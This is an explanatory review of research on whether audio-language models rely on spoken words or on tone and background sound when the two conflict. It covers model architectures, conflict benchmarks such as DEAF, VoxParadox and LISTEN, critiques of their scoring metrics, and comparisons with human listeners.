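# Whether audio-language models follow the words or the voice when the two conflict

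## What does speech carry besides words, and how does it reach a model?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input. People can talk to it or ask it about a recording, and it replies in text or in a synthetic voice. Unlike a typed message, speech gives the model the way someone said the words and whatever else the microphone picked up, and these usually agree with the words themselves.

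A speaker's words and voice sometimes conflict. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) wrote a scenario in which an AI agent working as a 911 dispatcher calls back after a call cuts out. The person who answers is crying but says that nothing is wrong and denies any emergency. Judged by the words alone, the call can be closed, but a human dispatcher would hear a reason to send someone. Bartelds and colleagues count sending someone as the right response, but all four commercial systems they tested closed the call. When words and voice conflict, which one determines a model's answer?

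*Spoken words* are what a perfect transcript of a recording would show. *Prosody* is the pitch, loudness, timing and emphasis a speaker gives them. A *paralinguistic cue* is anything a voice conveys beyond the words, such as emotion, age, accent or the speaker's identity. Prosody carries only some of these cues, since a voice can sound elderly or familiar at any pitch. *Background sound* is everything audible other than the speaker. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) collects cases where background sound should change what a phone agent does, such as a medical monitor beeping, a mayday underneath a routine radio check, or noise over the name of a drug. *Acoustic cue* covers any evidence in the sound that a transcript omits.

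Transcripts omit much of what speech conveys. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, point out that prosody can mark irony, settle an ambiguous sentence structure or turn a statement into a question. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PROSODYLM*, give the example of a user who feels low and says "I am feeling good" in an upset voice. A question mark or a note in brackets can preserve a little of this information, but the rest can reach the model only if the sound itself does.

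### From microphone to answer

The simplest voice agent is a *cascade*, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a text-only language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. Whatever the recogniser leaves out never reaches the language model, so a plain cascade cannot respond to a sob. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an engineering post from OpenAI, Uberti and Malkani (2026) give this loss and the delay of running three programs in a row as reasons for moving away from cascades. The design is still useful, though. In *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) call it a strong baseline for many tasks. It is also a useful comparison, because its score shows how well a system can do on words alone.

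A typical audio-language model passes speech through an audio encoder, a projector (which many papers call an adapter) and then a language model, without producing a written transcript first. *Voxtral* (2025) describes one such model, from the company Mistral AI, in enough detail that we can follow a clip through it, such as four seconds of the crying caller.

1. The waveform arrives as 16,000 samples a second, so 64,000 numbers.
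2. Every 10 milliseconds, a standard calculation measures the energy in 128 frequency bands. This gives 400 frames, which together make a spectrogram, a picture of the sound over time. The encoder expects 30 seconds, so padding brings the total to 3,000 frames.
3. The encoder halves that to 1,500 positions and passes them through a stack of layers in which each position can draw on all the others. Out come 1,500 vectors, 50 for each second.
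4. The projector merges every four vectors into one and converts the result to the format of the language model's own word vectors. That leaves 375 "audio tokens" of 80 milliseconds each, of which about 50 cover the actual speech.
5. The language model takes the audio tokens together with any written instruction, and produces its answer one text token at a time.

Fifty vectors for a sentence that would fill perhaps a dozen text tokens leaves plenty of room, on the face of it, for the crying as well as the words. Nor does the arithmetic of the last step favour either. Arora and colleagues write it, for this whole class of models, as

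$$t' = \mathrm{Seq}\left(\mathrm{Adp}^{\mathrm{sp}}(H^{\mathrm{sp}}),\ \mathrm{Adp}^{\mathrm{txt}}(X^{\mathrm{txt}})\right)$$

where $H^{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the encoder's output, $X^{\mathrm{txt}}$ is the written input, each $\mathrm{Adp}$ converts its input to the shared format, $\mathrm{Seq}$ is the language model and $t'$ is the next token of the answer. Audio and text simply form one long sequence. If a model prefers one to the other, the preference comes from what its parts learned.

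### What the parts learned to do

Voxtral's encoder comes from Whisper, the speech recogniser that OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). This is the common choice: *Whisper-AuT* (2026) describes audio-language models as typically relying on Whisper for their input. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with transcripts, and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits that variety for its robustness to noise, accents and speaking styles. Robustness is exactly what a transcriber needs. But it means that a tearful "nothing is wrong" and a calm one have the same target output, so training gives the encoder no direct reason to keep them apart. (It may keep them apart anyway. Whether the voice survives inside these models is an empirical matter, and people have looked.)

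The language model was trained on text, so its training had even less to do with voices. It also has most of the parameters. In the larger Voxtral, the language model accounts for 22.9 billion of the 24.3 billion parameters and the encoder for 640 million.

Joining the two could in principle teach the language model to use tone, but Voxtral's training gives it few occasions to learn this. In pretraining, the model received a stretch of audio and had to produce either its transcript or the text that came next. Tone might help a little with the second task, since angry speech tends to be followed by more angry speech, but the words just spoken usually give the same hint. For later training, a text-only model wrote questions and answers from transcripts of long recordings, with instructions to phrase them as if they came from listening. In the last stage, a reward model ranked candidate replies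 using a transcript in place of the audio. The 80-millisecond token length was also chosen by comparing transcription errors and question-answering scores, neither of which depends much on how anyone sounds.

Some newer encoders do not start from Whisper, but speech recognition still dominates their training. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that Alibaba's Qwen team trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, 90% of it speech-recognition data and 10% "audio understanding". The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a successor trained on 40 million hours of audio-text pairs generated by the team's own speech recogniser. Each of its tokens covers twice as much audio as one of Voxtral's. The complete Qwen3.5-Omni model then learned from over 100 million hours of audio-visual material, so the encoder's training is only part of the model's training.

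*Realtime voice systems* take speech in and return speech in a live exchange. OpenAI announced one, GPT-Realtime-2, in May in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Because audio goes directly into the model, a realtime system can in principle preserve what transcription loses. Text is still part of the design, however. Qwen3.5-Omni has a "Thinker" that generates text and a "Talker" that turns the Thinker's text and internal representations into speech, so the content of a reply is produced as text before it is spoken. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time, sends harder requests to a separate frontier model. Uberti and Malkani add that parts of the surrounding analytics and safety infrastructure work on discrete messages, which a server assembles from partial transcripts and timing signals.

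Other speech models convert sound into discrete units, or tokens, from a fixed codebook, and the choice of token affects how much of the voice they keep. Arora and colleagues distinguish phonetic tokens, which track the sounds of words and lose much of the speaker's identity, from codec tokens, which come from audio compression and keep more acoustic detail. Qian and colleagues suspect that many common schemes lose prosody in this conversion. They also found that pretraining a language model on 30,000 hours of such tokens taught it little or nothing about prosody.

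### Why an ordinary test score does not settle it

If a test plays emotional speech to a model and asks it to name the emotion, the model can do well without using the speaker's tone of voice, because sad people mostly say sad things. It can transcribe the speech internally and infer the emotion from the transcript.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the point in terms of information. For a task with correct label $Y$, audio $A$ and transcript $T$, the *acoustic surplus* is

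$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the surplus is near zero, the transcript already holds what the task needs, and a good score says nothing about listening. Emotion recognition ought to have a large surplus. Yet on MELD, 2,610 utterances from the sitcom *Friends* with seven emotion labels, a cascade that saw only transcripts scored 51.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the audio, scored 51.9%, and three open models with the audio scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. On a sarcasm test Gemini did beat the cascade, 68.1% to 60.0%, so the audio was not useless to it. But a tie like the one on MELD is uninformative by itself: two systems can reach the same total by getting different items right.

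Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, ran the comparison within a single model. On recordings whose words and tone expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 38.8% of the time from the transcript alone and 37.6% from the audio alone. A reader can't tell from the audio score alone whether the model used the words or the tone.

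How much of prosody can one recover from the words? Wolf and colleagues measured this on 585 hours of English audiobooks from 2,456 speakers. For every word they extracted loudness, duration, pitch, any following pause, and "prominence", a composite of how strongly the word stands out. They then trained language models to predict each feature from the text, and estimated the redundancy as

$$\mathrm{MI}(P;W) = H(P) - H(P \mid W)$$

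the uncertainty about the prosodic feature $P$ minus the uncertainty that remains once the text $W$ is known. For a word's prominence relative to the three words before it, the whole surrounding text gave 0.48 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), more than twice what the word alone gave. In plainer terms, knowing the text shrinks the effective range of plausible values by a bit over a third. Their entropy estimates imply about 0.74 nats for duration, 0.62 for pauses and 0.30 for loudness. These figures do not convert into a percentage of prosody that is redundant, because the entropy of a continuous quantity has no natural zero. They do show substantial overlap for every feature, and also that the text never predicted prosody completely.

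Audiobooks probably overstate how much words and tone overlap, because a narrator performs what is on the page and has no reason to sound at odds with it, unlike a frightened person on the phone. Still, the tone may well match the words in much of the speech that models learn from. When the words already predict the tone, a model gains little during training from learning to use the tone too.

### A small model that had both

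In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) trained models to listen to a spoken question and a spoken document, both natural recordings, and mark the stretch of the document that contains the answer. They made two altered copies of the data. In one, they flattened pitch and loudness, which left the words in a robotic monotone. In the other, they filtered out everything above 300 hertz, which left a muffled murmur with its melody and rhythm. They trained a model on each version, including the original, and tested each model on all three. Their system was much smaller than today's audio-language models, so the study is only a starting point for understanding current ones.

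| Trained on | Tested on ordinary speech | Tested on flattened speech (mostly words) | Tested on filtered speech (mostly prosody) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 36.0 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
| Flattened speech | 29.3 | 33.4 | 8.2 |
| Filtered speech | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

The scores measure overlap with the correct stretch, out of 100, on 408 hand-checked questions. Replacing the document with white noise gave 6.0. Training on the murmur alone reached 18.3, so the murmur contained something useful. A model trained on ordinary speech, which contains the same melody plus the words, scored only 10.6 on the murmur. Part of that drop may just reflect unfamiliar, muffled audio, but the mixed-training runs are harder to explain that way. When Chi and colleagues trained on all the filtered speech plus 5% of each of the other two sets, the model's error on speech with intelligible words fell quickly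 to about the level of its error on filtered speech. When they used all three sets in full, its error on filtered speech ended up higher than in the runs with fewer words to learn from, because the model relied on the words as an easier source of answers.

Two things weaken the result. The questions mostly concern names, places and dates, so tone can help little beyond marking which passages the speaker stressed. A good share of the words could also still be recovered from the murmur, since a speech recogniser that Chi and colleagues trained on similarly filtered audio had a word error rate of 44.5% on the same test set. They argue from the pattern across filter settings that leftover words do not account for the whole score. That seems right, but 18.3 is best read as an upper estimate of what this model could do with melody and rhythm alone.

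### Two kinds of competing text

In that experiment, the acoustic cue competed with the spoken words, which are part of the same recording and pass through the same encoder. The cue can also compete with *supplied text*, meaning a transcript, description or claim that someone puts in the prompt beside the recording. Supplied text enters at the other slot of the equation above, as ordinary written tokens like those the language model originally learned from. Chen and colleagues distinguish spoken words from supplied text by testing with the transcript only, the audio only (which still contains the words as sound), and both together.

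A developer can leave out a transcript in the prompt if it is overriding the voice, but can't remove the spoken words from a recording without damaging the voice too. Even a 300-hertz filter leaves some of the words behind.

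## How does a conflict test work, and what do its scores show?

Researchers make the words in a recording misleading because nobody can cleanly remove them. In a *conflict item*, the words point to one answer and the voice or background sound points to another. If a model's answer to a question about the sound matches the words, it probably came from the words. The scores that researchers compute from these items are easy to misread, and one of them even gives zero to a perfect listener.

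### Building an item

In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on conflicts involving emotion, background sound and speaker identity. Their emotion clips come from a dataset that Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) built for *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. One item takes four steps.

1. Choose a sentence. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 of them, with angry, happy, sad or neutral content. One of the happy ones is "I can't stop smiling after our date last night."
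2. Give it a delivery that contradicts it. A speech synthesiser receives the sentence together with about 30 seconds of a real person speaking sadly, and imitates the manner. The result is a happy sentence in a sad voice.
3. Ask about the voice. Xiong and colleagues used the question "What is the emotional tone of the speaker's voice?" and let the model answer in its own words.
4. Sort the answer. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the answer along with the two labels. It files "sad" or a synonym as correct, "happy" or "cheerful" as a trap, and everything else as other, including refusals and answers that name both emotions.

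Corrêa and colleagues ran every sentence through three synthesisers in all four emotions, producing 1,248 clips. The voice matches the words in 312 of them and doesn't in the other 936.

Much the same method works for other cues. For background sound, Xiong and colleagues mixed a sentence about one place with noise from another, such as a sentence about a kitchen with traffic noise, at five loudness levels. For speaker identity, they had a synthetic young voice speak an old person's lines, or a male voice speak a woman's. They also added text prompts. The second level of their test pairs a matched clip with a prompt that misdescribes the voice, so only the prompt is misleading. The third pairs a conflict clip with a prompt that supports the misleading words.

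Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, used a more direct contradiction. In their benchmark, VoxParadox, speakers make false statements about their own voices. For example, someone who sounds elderly claims to be a child, or several people say that only one person is talking. The benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice items across ten tasks, and the options always include both the true answer and the false one. The researchers mostly controlled the vocal properties directly instead of relying on a synthesiser to produce a requested style. They set pitch, volume and speed by signal processing, and the number of speakers by splicing together voices they had chosen. They couldn't control emotion this way, so they ran a separate emotion classifier over those clips and discarded any that were misclassified or ambiguous.

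A test can set a recording against supplied text without altering the recording. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, took real recordings of volunteers in eight languages and changed one element of each transcript, such as "three cats" to "five cats". The model received the recording and the altered transcript and, in this example, had to choose between three and five. A model that "follows the audio" here is following the spoken words, so the test shows whether it favors speech over writing but doesn't show whether it responds to how people sound.

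### Ruling out other explanations

A model might get a conflict item wrong because it can't recognise sadness in any voice or didn't understand the question, rather than because the words and voice conflict. Researchers add control conditions to check for these other causes.

The simplest control is a matched clip, which has the same sentence in a voice that agrees with the words. If a model fails on this clip, the conflict isn't the main problem. Success is less informative, because the model can get the answer from the words alone.

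Neutral sentences, meant to give no hint of the emotion, only partly fix this, because a model that answers from the words will tend to label them "neutral" whatever the voice conveys. Corrêa and colleagues allowed "neutral" as one of four answers. Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, gave that answer for 77% to 87% of the neutral sentences, depending on the synthesiser, even though three quarters of those sentences were spoken in an angry, happy or sad voice.

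In tests of background sound, researchers can leave out the speech. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, played models two sounds in a row and asked which came first. Step-Audio-2-mini, an open model, got 72.6% right from the sounds alone. It got 96.8% when a speaker also described the order correctly, and 7.5% when the speaker reversed the order. Someone who saw only the 96.8% would overestimate how well the model hears the sounds. In tests of the voice, this control isn't available, and "audio only" means only that the prompt contains no supplied text.

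As a partial substitute, Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards. Reversed speech is unintelligible but keeps its pitch, loudness and timbre. Where the right answer depends on order, as with rising and falling intonation, they reversed the answers too. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 38.8%, and the share of its answers that matched the false claim fell from 68.5% to 28.9%. Most of the questions have four options, so 28.9% is close to what guessing would give. Reversal also makes a voice sound strange, which if anything should have made the task harder.

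For supplied text, Billa tested models on the recording alone, the transcript alone, the two in agreement and the two in conflict. A further control replaced the recording with its own transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts. If a model picks the wrong text just as often in this control, its errors come from trouble following instructions and have little to do with sound. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of Billa's test with the audio first and with the text first, in case the model favours whatever comes last.

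### Counting the answers

Most of the scores are plain proportions. If $N$ conflict items produce $N_C$ correct answers, $N_T$ traps and $N_O$ others, Xiong and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{N_C}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{TDS} = \frac{N_T}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{OR} = \frac{N_O}{N}$$

where TDS is the *text dominance score* and OR the "other" rate. The three add up to 1. The *adversarial-label agreement* that Pang and colleagues use is the multiple-choice counterpart of TDS, the share of items on which the model picks the option that the transcript asserts.

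Accuracy should be reported with the share of answers that match the words, because a model can be wrong without following the words. Accuracy also depends on which clips are averaged. On conflict clips alone, a model that answers purely from the words scores 0% and one that guesses among four emotions scores 25%. Corrêa and colleagues averaged over all four deliveries of each sentence, one of which matches the words, so a model that answers purely from the words also scores 25%. On one synthesiser's clips of explicit sentences (those that name the emotion), 25.0% of Audio Flamingo 3's answers matched the voice, the same as random guessing, but 100.0% matched the words.

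A falling trap rate doesn't prove that a model hears better, either. Wang, Li and Yoshino asked models whether a given sound was present while a speaker made a claim about it, and measured how often the answer followed a false claim. For MOSS-Audio, another open model, this *speech-following rate* fell from 67.5% to 24.1% when a prompt warned that spoken claims might be false. But the model's accuracy, averaged over questions whose true answer was yes and those whose true answer was no, barely moved, from 65.7% to 64.9%. The model had mostly switched to answering no. It was right about 94.5% of the absent sounds, up from 60.8%, but only 35.4% of the present ones, down from 69.9%.

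Two scores for supplied text have similar names and measure different things. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *When Audio and Text Disagree*, ran each item first without any description of the sound and then with a false one. Their *text influence rate* for false text is

$$\mathrm{TIR} = \frac{\Delta_{ci}}{N}$$

where $\Delta_{ci}$ counts the answers that went from correct to incorrect. They define $N$ as the total number of items, but their results imply a different divisor. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, answered 87.5% of questions about everyday sounds correctly without text and 1.5% with false text, and its reported rate is 98.3%. False text can't spoil more answers than were right to begin with, so a share of all items could not exceed 87.5%. Dividing by the items that were right at first gives $(87.5 - 1.5)/87.5 = 98.3\%$. The figure therefore makes sense as the share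 of correct answers that the false text overturned.

Billa's *text dominance ratio* needs only the conflict run:

$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{\text{followed text}}{\text{followed text} + \text{followed audio}}$$

A model that mishears 40 of 100 recordings and ignores the transcript would have a text influence rate of 0, because the text changed none of its answers. Its text dominance ratio would be 40%, because on a question with two options every mishearing leads it to the transcript's answer. In Billa's audio-only condition, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 97.2% of the questions correctly, so mishearing can explain only a small part of its 16.6% text dominance ratio. Qwen2-Audio answered 77.9% correctly, so mishearing could account for up to 22 points of its 63.2% ratio.

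### A score that a perfect listener would fail

Xiong and colleagues wanted a score that would also show whether a model reacts to the voice at all. They compared each conflict clip with a matched clip of the same sentence and counted how often the grader's label changed. This is the *acoustic sensitivity score*:

$$\mathrm{ASS} = \frac{N_{\text{changed}}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $N_{\text{changed}}$ the number in which the two clips received different labels (correct, trap or other). The *acoustic robustness score*, their main measure, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and accuracy:

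$$\mathrm{ARS} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Acc} \cdot \mathrm{ASS}}{\mathrm{Acc} + \mathrm{ASS}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. On the emotion clips, Audio Flamingo 3 had an accuracy of 14.6% and a sensitivity of 81.1%, which gives

$$\frac{2 \times 14.6 \times 81.1}{14.6 + 81.1} \approx 24.7\%$$

or 24.8% in the published table, presumably because of rounding. It looks as if the model reacts to the voice most of the time but seldom gets it right.

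A model can have high sensitivity without reacting to the voice, because the grader's label can change when the model's answer doesn't. A model that uses only the words will answer "happy" both times it hears the sentence about the date. The grader marks that answer correct when the voice is happy and as a trap when the voice is sad. Because the label changed, the item counts as sensitive. The same thing happens across the whole test, so this model's sensitivity is 100%.

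A perfect listener does no better. It answers "happy" and then "sad", and both answers are correct, so the label stays the same. Its sensitivity is therefore 0%, which makes its robustness 0% too. The table gives the scores for both cases and two others, calculated from the definitions. The guesser's scores assume that the grader labels wrong answers on matched clips as "other".

| Imaginary model | Accuracy on conflict clips | Sensitivity (ASS) | Robustness (ARS) |
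|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the words alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always names the emotion in the voice | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Right on every matched clip and half the conflict clips | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses among four emotions | 25% | 56% | 35% |

For any model that gets all the matched clips right, sensitivity is $1 - \mathrm{Acc}$ and robustness is $2\,\mathrm{Acc}(1-\mathrm{Acc})$. Robustness therefore peaks at 50% accuracy and falls as accuracy rises further. In the actual results for the speaker clips, the open model SALMONN was right 72.8% of the time and had a sensitivity of 27.2%, which gave it a robustness of 39.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 54.7% of the time but had a higher robustness of 47.1%.

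Xiong and colleagues take high sensitivity combined with low robustness as a sign that models perceive the sound but don't rely on it. But in a note to their sensitivity figures, they call the score an upper bound on how often the response itself changes. That undoes the argument, because a model that can't detect tone can still score high. Models may well perceive more than they use, but this score can't show it. The paper's accuracy and text dominance figures are better to use because they don't have this problem.

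A sounder measure of sensitivity would be based on the answers themselves. Corrêa and colleagues come close with Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Every sentence in their set comes in all four deliveries, so if a model used only the words, its answers would show no association with the voice. Over 4,978 answers from four models, the association was 0.08 with the voice and 0.65 with the words, so the models did react to the voice, but barely.

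### When is following the words a mistake?

Calling an answer a trap assumes that the model should have gone by the sound, which depends on what it was asked to do. Corrêa and colleagues told models to use "tone of voice only" and ignore what the words meant. Billa warned models that the transcript might be wrong and asked them to answer based on what they heard. Wang, Deng and colleagues were less strict, telling models that the description might be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant and that they should use it with discretion. A model that trusted a wrong description in that test could answer wrongly while still following the instructions.

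Some questions in VoxParadox have less clear correct answers. One asks for the speaker's gender after a voice that the benchmark labels male has said "Being female, I feel empowered". Outside a test, what people say about their own gender is usually better evidence than their pitch. Xiong and colleagues ask for the *perceived* gender, which avoids this problem. The question "How does the speaker feel?" has a similar weakness, because people with flat or gloomy voices are sometimes happy.

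Psychologists studied this kind of conflict in people long before audio-language models existed. *Processing of Spoken Emotions in Schizophrenia* describes a standard listening test, the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech, which uses the same kind of mismatched sentences under three instructions. Listeners rate the emotion in the tone alone, in the words alone, or in the sentence as a whole. Under the first two instructions, they can go wrong by letting the other cue influence their rating. The third has no right answer and measures how much weight they give each cue. Conflict tests for models mostly resemble the tone-only task, so a high trap rate shows that a model fails to set the words aside when asked, but it doesn't show how a model should weigh words and tone in an open conversation.

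### What people do with the same conflict

People can't fully set the words aside either. *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language* (Shakuf, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier work with this test, in which native English speakers let both cues influence their ratings even when one was irrelevant, and gave more weight to tone than to words. In *The Interplay Between Emotional Semantics and Prosody* (Carbone, Filippi and Petrone, 2025), 77 French listeners rated an actress's sentences, and tone conveyed emotion more effectively than words did. But none of the sentences set one emotion against another, so this is evidence about how strong each cue is by itself.

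Human results vary too much to conclude that people go by tone and models go by words. In *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003) asked people to judge one cue and ignore the other. Americans found the words harder to ignore, while Japanese participants found the tone harder. Bilingual speakers of Tagalog and English in the Philippines were drawn to the tone in both languages, which suggests that culture matters more here than language. The difference seems to start early. In *Take your word or tone for it?*, Yang, Wang and Wang (2021) had 241 children aged four to nine play a similar game, and the Chinese children paid more attention to tone and less to word meaning than the European American children did.

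Language has some effect on how much listeners rely on the voice. Japanese listeners rely on it heavily when a mismatched sentence is in English or in a language they don't know, and less when it is in Japanese. This is to be expected, since words they barely understand have little influence on them. Experiments with Mandarin speakers have had conflicting results, perhaps because some gave listeners two emotions to choose from and others gave them seven.

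So people can favor words too. In experiments of this kind, though, the cue that people should ignore typically slows them down and lowers their accuracy by a few points, but it doesn't usually determine their answers.

To see how well people do on the clips that the models failed, Xiong and colleagues gave four annotators 100 random conflict clips of each type as multiple-choice questions and collected 976 votes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

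| Clips | Accuracy, all votes | Accuracy where at least three annotators agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 51.7% | 69.4% | 0.35 |
| Background sound | 75.0% | 88.4% | 0.68 |
| Speaker age and gender | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

Everyone heard the same thing in the speaker clips, and it was what the designers intended, so a model that gets them wrong is missing something obvious. On the emotion clips, people chose the intended emotion only about half the time and often disagreed with each other, so a model that heard as well as a typical person would score around 52%, not 100%. The best model scored far lower, at 14.6%, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The annotators picked from a list, where a guess is sometimes right, while the models answered freely and could lose points for vague answers. Human accuracy also doesn't show whether annotators who chose the wrong emotion chose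 the one the words suggested.

### Synthetic voices, graders and answer formats

The most likely reason for the low human score on emotion is the quality of the synthetic voices. When Corrêa and colleagues had 40 people judge a sample of their clips, accuracy was 39.4% for the weakest of the three synthesisers, 58.1% for the second and 62.0% for the best, compared with 70.8% for real emotional recordings. The "correct" label is the emotion the synthesiser was told to imitate, and in many clips the imitation evidently failed. Listeners identified the tone of the sentences that Carbone and colleagues used 99.3% of the time, but a professional actress had recorded those sentences and the researchers had picked the clearest recordings.

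Weak acting doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. Corrêa and colleagues also ran an ordinary emotion classifier, which uses only the sound, and it identified the intended emotion in 46% to 53% of the clips. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on recordings from the same database that supplied the voices to imitate, but the clips still contained some audible cues to the intended emotion. The cleanest fix would be to score models only on clips whose emotion most listeners agree on.

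Synthetic speech might also affect a model in ways that have nothing to do with acting. Billa tested this by re-recording all 57,602 spoken sentences with a synthesiser. The text dominance ratio fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4o, did not change significantly for Gemini, and rose by 3.5 and 2.2 points for the two open models. These shifts are small compared with the differences between models. But the test concerned conflicts over which words the speaker said, so it doesn't show that a synthetic sob works as well as a real one. Synthesis does give researchers more control. Wang, Li and Yoshino could pair one recording of a dog with several different claims while holding the speaker, timing and loudness constant, which would be hard to do with natural speech across their 616,031 clips.

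A language model grades the open answers. It has to decide whether "subdued" counts as sad or neutral, and whether "a lively indoor space" counts as a restaurant. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce bias in ambiguous cases, which they did not have people check on a large scale. The bias probably matters least for answers that clearly fall for the trap, such as calling a weeping voice cheerful, and most when the grader must choose between "correct" and "other".

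Multiple choice removes the need for a grader but shows the model the false answer. In VoxParadox, the speaker says "I'm happy" and "Happiness" is one of the four options, so a model can choose it by matching words, without assessing the speaker at all. It is unclear whether the model would have answered "happy" if it hadn't been given the options. Test items can also be faulty. Native speakers checked 40 of Billa's items in each of three languages and judged 97.5% of the English items valid, 92.5% of the Japanese and 90% of the Portuguese.

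The number of options also changes what a percentage means. On Billa's two-way questions, a model with no preference between text and audio would follow the text 50% of the time. Wang, Li and Yoshino asked which sound was audible and gave five options. A model choosing at random would follow the speaker on 20% of those questions, so following the speaker on 50% shows a strong pull towards the words. An open-ended test has no fixed chance level.

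## When tone and words disagree about emotion, which does the model report?

Models usually report the emotion in the words, but the evidence is mixed. Some models detect tone fairly well until the words contradict it. Others can't name the emotion in a voice even when the words are neutral. In two recent studies, models made the opposite error, reporting sarcasm or pain in voices that had none.

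### Neutral words and emotional voices

Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well from transcript and audio on Chen and colleagues' matched clips. These clips are part of a larger benchmark, LISTEN, which has 7,939 multiple-choice questions in four conditions.

| Condition | Questions | Words | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 3,428 | Neutral, such as "Kids are talking by the door" | Actors express a range of emotions |
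| Matched | 3,155 | Emotional | The same emotion |
| Mismatched | 381 | Emotional | A different emotion, in sarcastic lines from sitcoms |
| Paralinguistic | 975 | None | Laughs, sighs and breathing |

In every condition but the last, Chen and colleagues gave the models the transcript, the recording or both. One of their six models accepts only text, so only five processed audio. All of them date from 2025.

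A model that says "neutral" most of the time will be right whenever a neutral clip comes along. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues calculated what each model would score if its answers had nothing to do with the clips:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model gives answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the share of clips whose correct answer is $i$. Suppose 20% of the clips are neutral and 30% are angry, and a model answers "neutral" 70% of the time and "angry" the other 30%. Randomly shuffling its answers among the clips would still give an average accuracy of $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 23\%$. This *prediction-marginal baseline* is in brackets below.

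| Model | Neutral text, audio only | Neutral text, audio and transcript | Mismatched, audio only | Mismatched, audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% (12.8) | 41.7% (12.9) | 36.9% (22.5) | 42.6% (23.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% (10.7) | 24.6% (11.0) | 35.8% (15.5) | 38.0% (18.5) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0% (10.9) | 19.8% (11.8) | 38.5% (29.5) | 39.1% (23.6) |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3% (11.3) | 25.3% (11.8) | 37.4% (26.7) | 39.1% (25.2) |
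| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5% (11.5) | 15.2% (12.1) | 36.0% (31.0) | 36.0% (32.0) |
| Always the commonest label | 16.9% | 16.9% | 39.0% | 39.0% |

On recordings of the neutral sentences, four of the five models scored clearly above 16.9%, the most a model could score if it only transcribed. Such a model would answer "neutral" nearly every time, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for 96.6% of the transcripts, and no emotion accounts for more than 16.9% of the recordings. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that these models "transcribe" more than they listen is therefore too strong for these sentences.

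The baseline makes the models look a little better than they are because it pools questions with different numbers of options, and on a question with only five, a blind guess is right 20% of the time. Baichuan-Omni's 16.5% may therefore be no better than guessing. But guessing can't explain the pattern of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, which shows that it can recognise some emotion from audio alone, though weakly. It labelled 40% of the angry clips "angry" but almost none of the sad or neutral ones. It also recognised 39% of the sad clips, but it labelled 43% of the angry clips and 55% of the sad ones "neutral", and it recognised only 8% of the surprised ones.

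Adding the transcript helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score by 14 points, even though the transcript only repeats neutral words already in the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni's recognition of angry clips fell from 38% to 11%, and of frightened clips from 46% to 14%. Most of the newly wrong answers were "neutral". The prompts may explain part of the drop, because many in this condition told the model to combine the words with the delivery. Still, the drop seems robust. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) retested some models on LISTEN's neutral sentences, this time with a neutral clip for comparison, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 28.2% from audio alone and 18.5% with transcripts as well.

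### What LISTEN shows about conflict

The mismatched condition, which sets tone against words, is the weakest part of the benchmark. The best score, 42.6%, is only 3.6 points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common label. With at most 381 questions, the standard error is at least about 2.5 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

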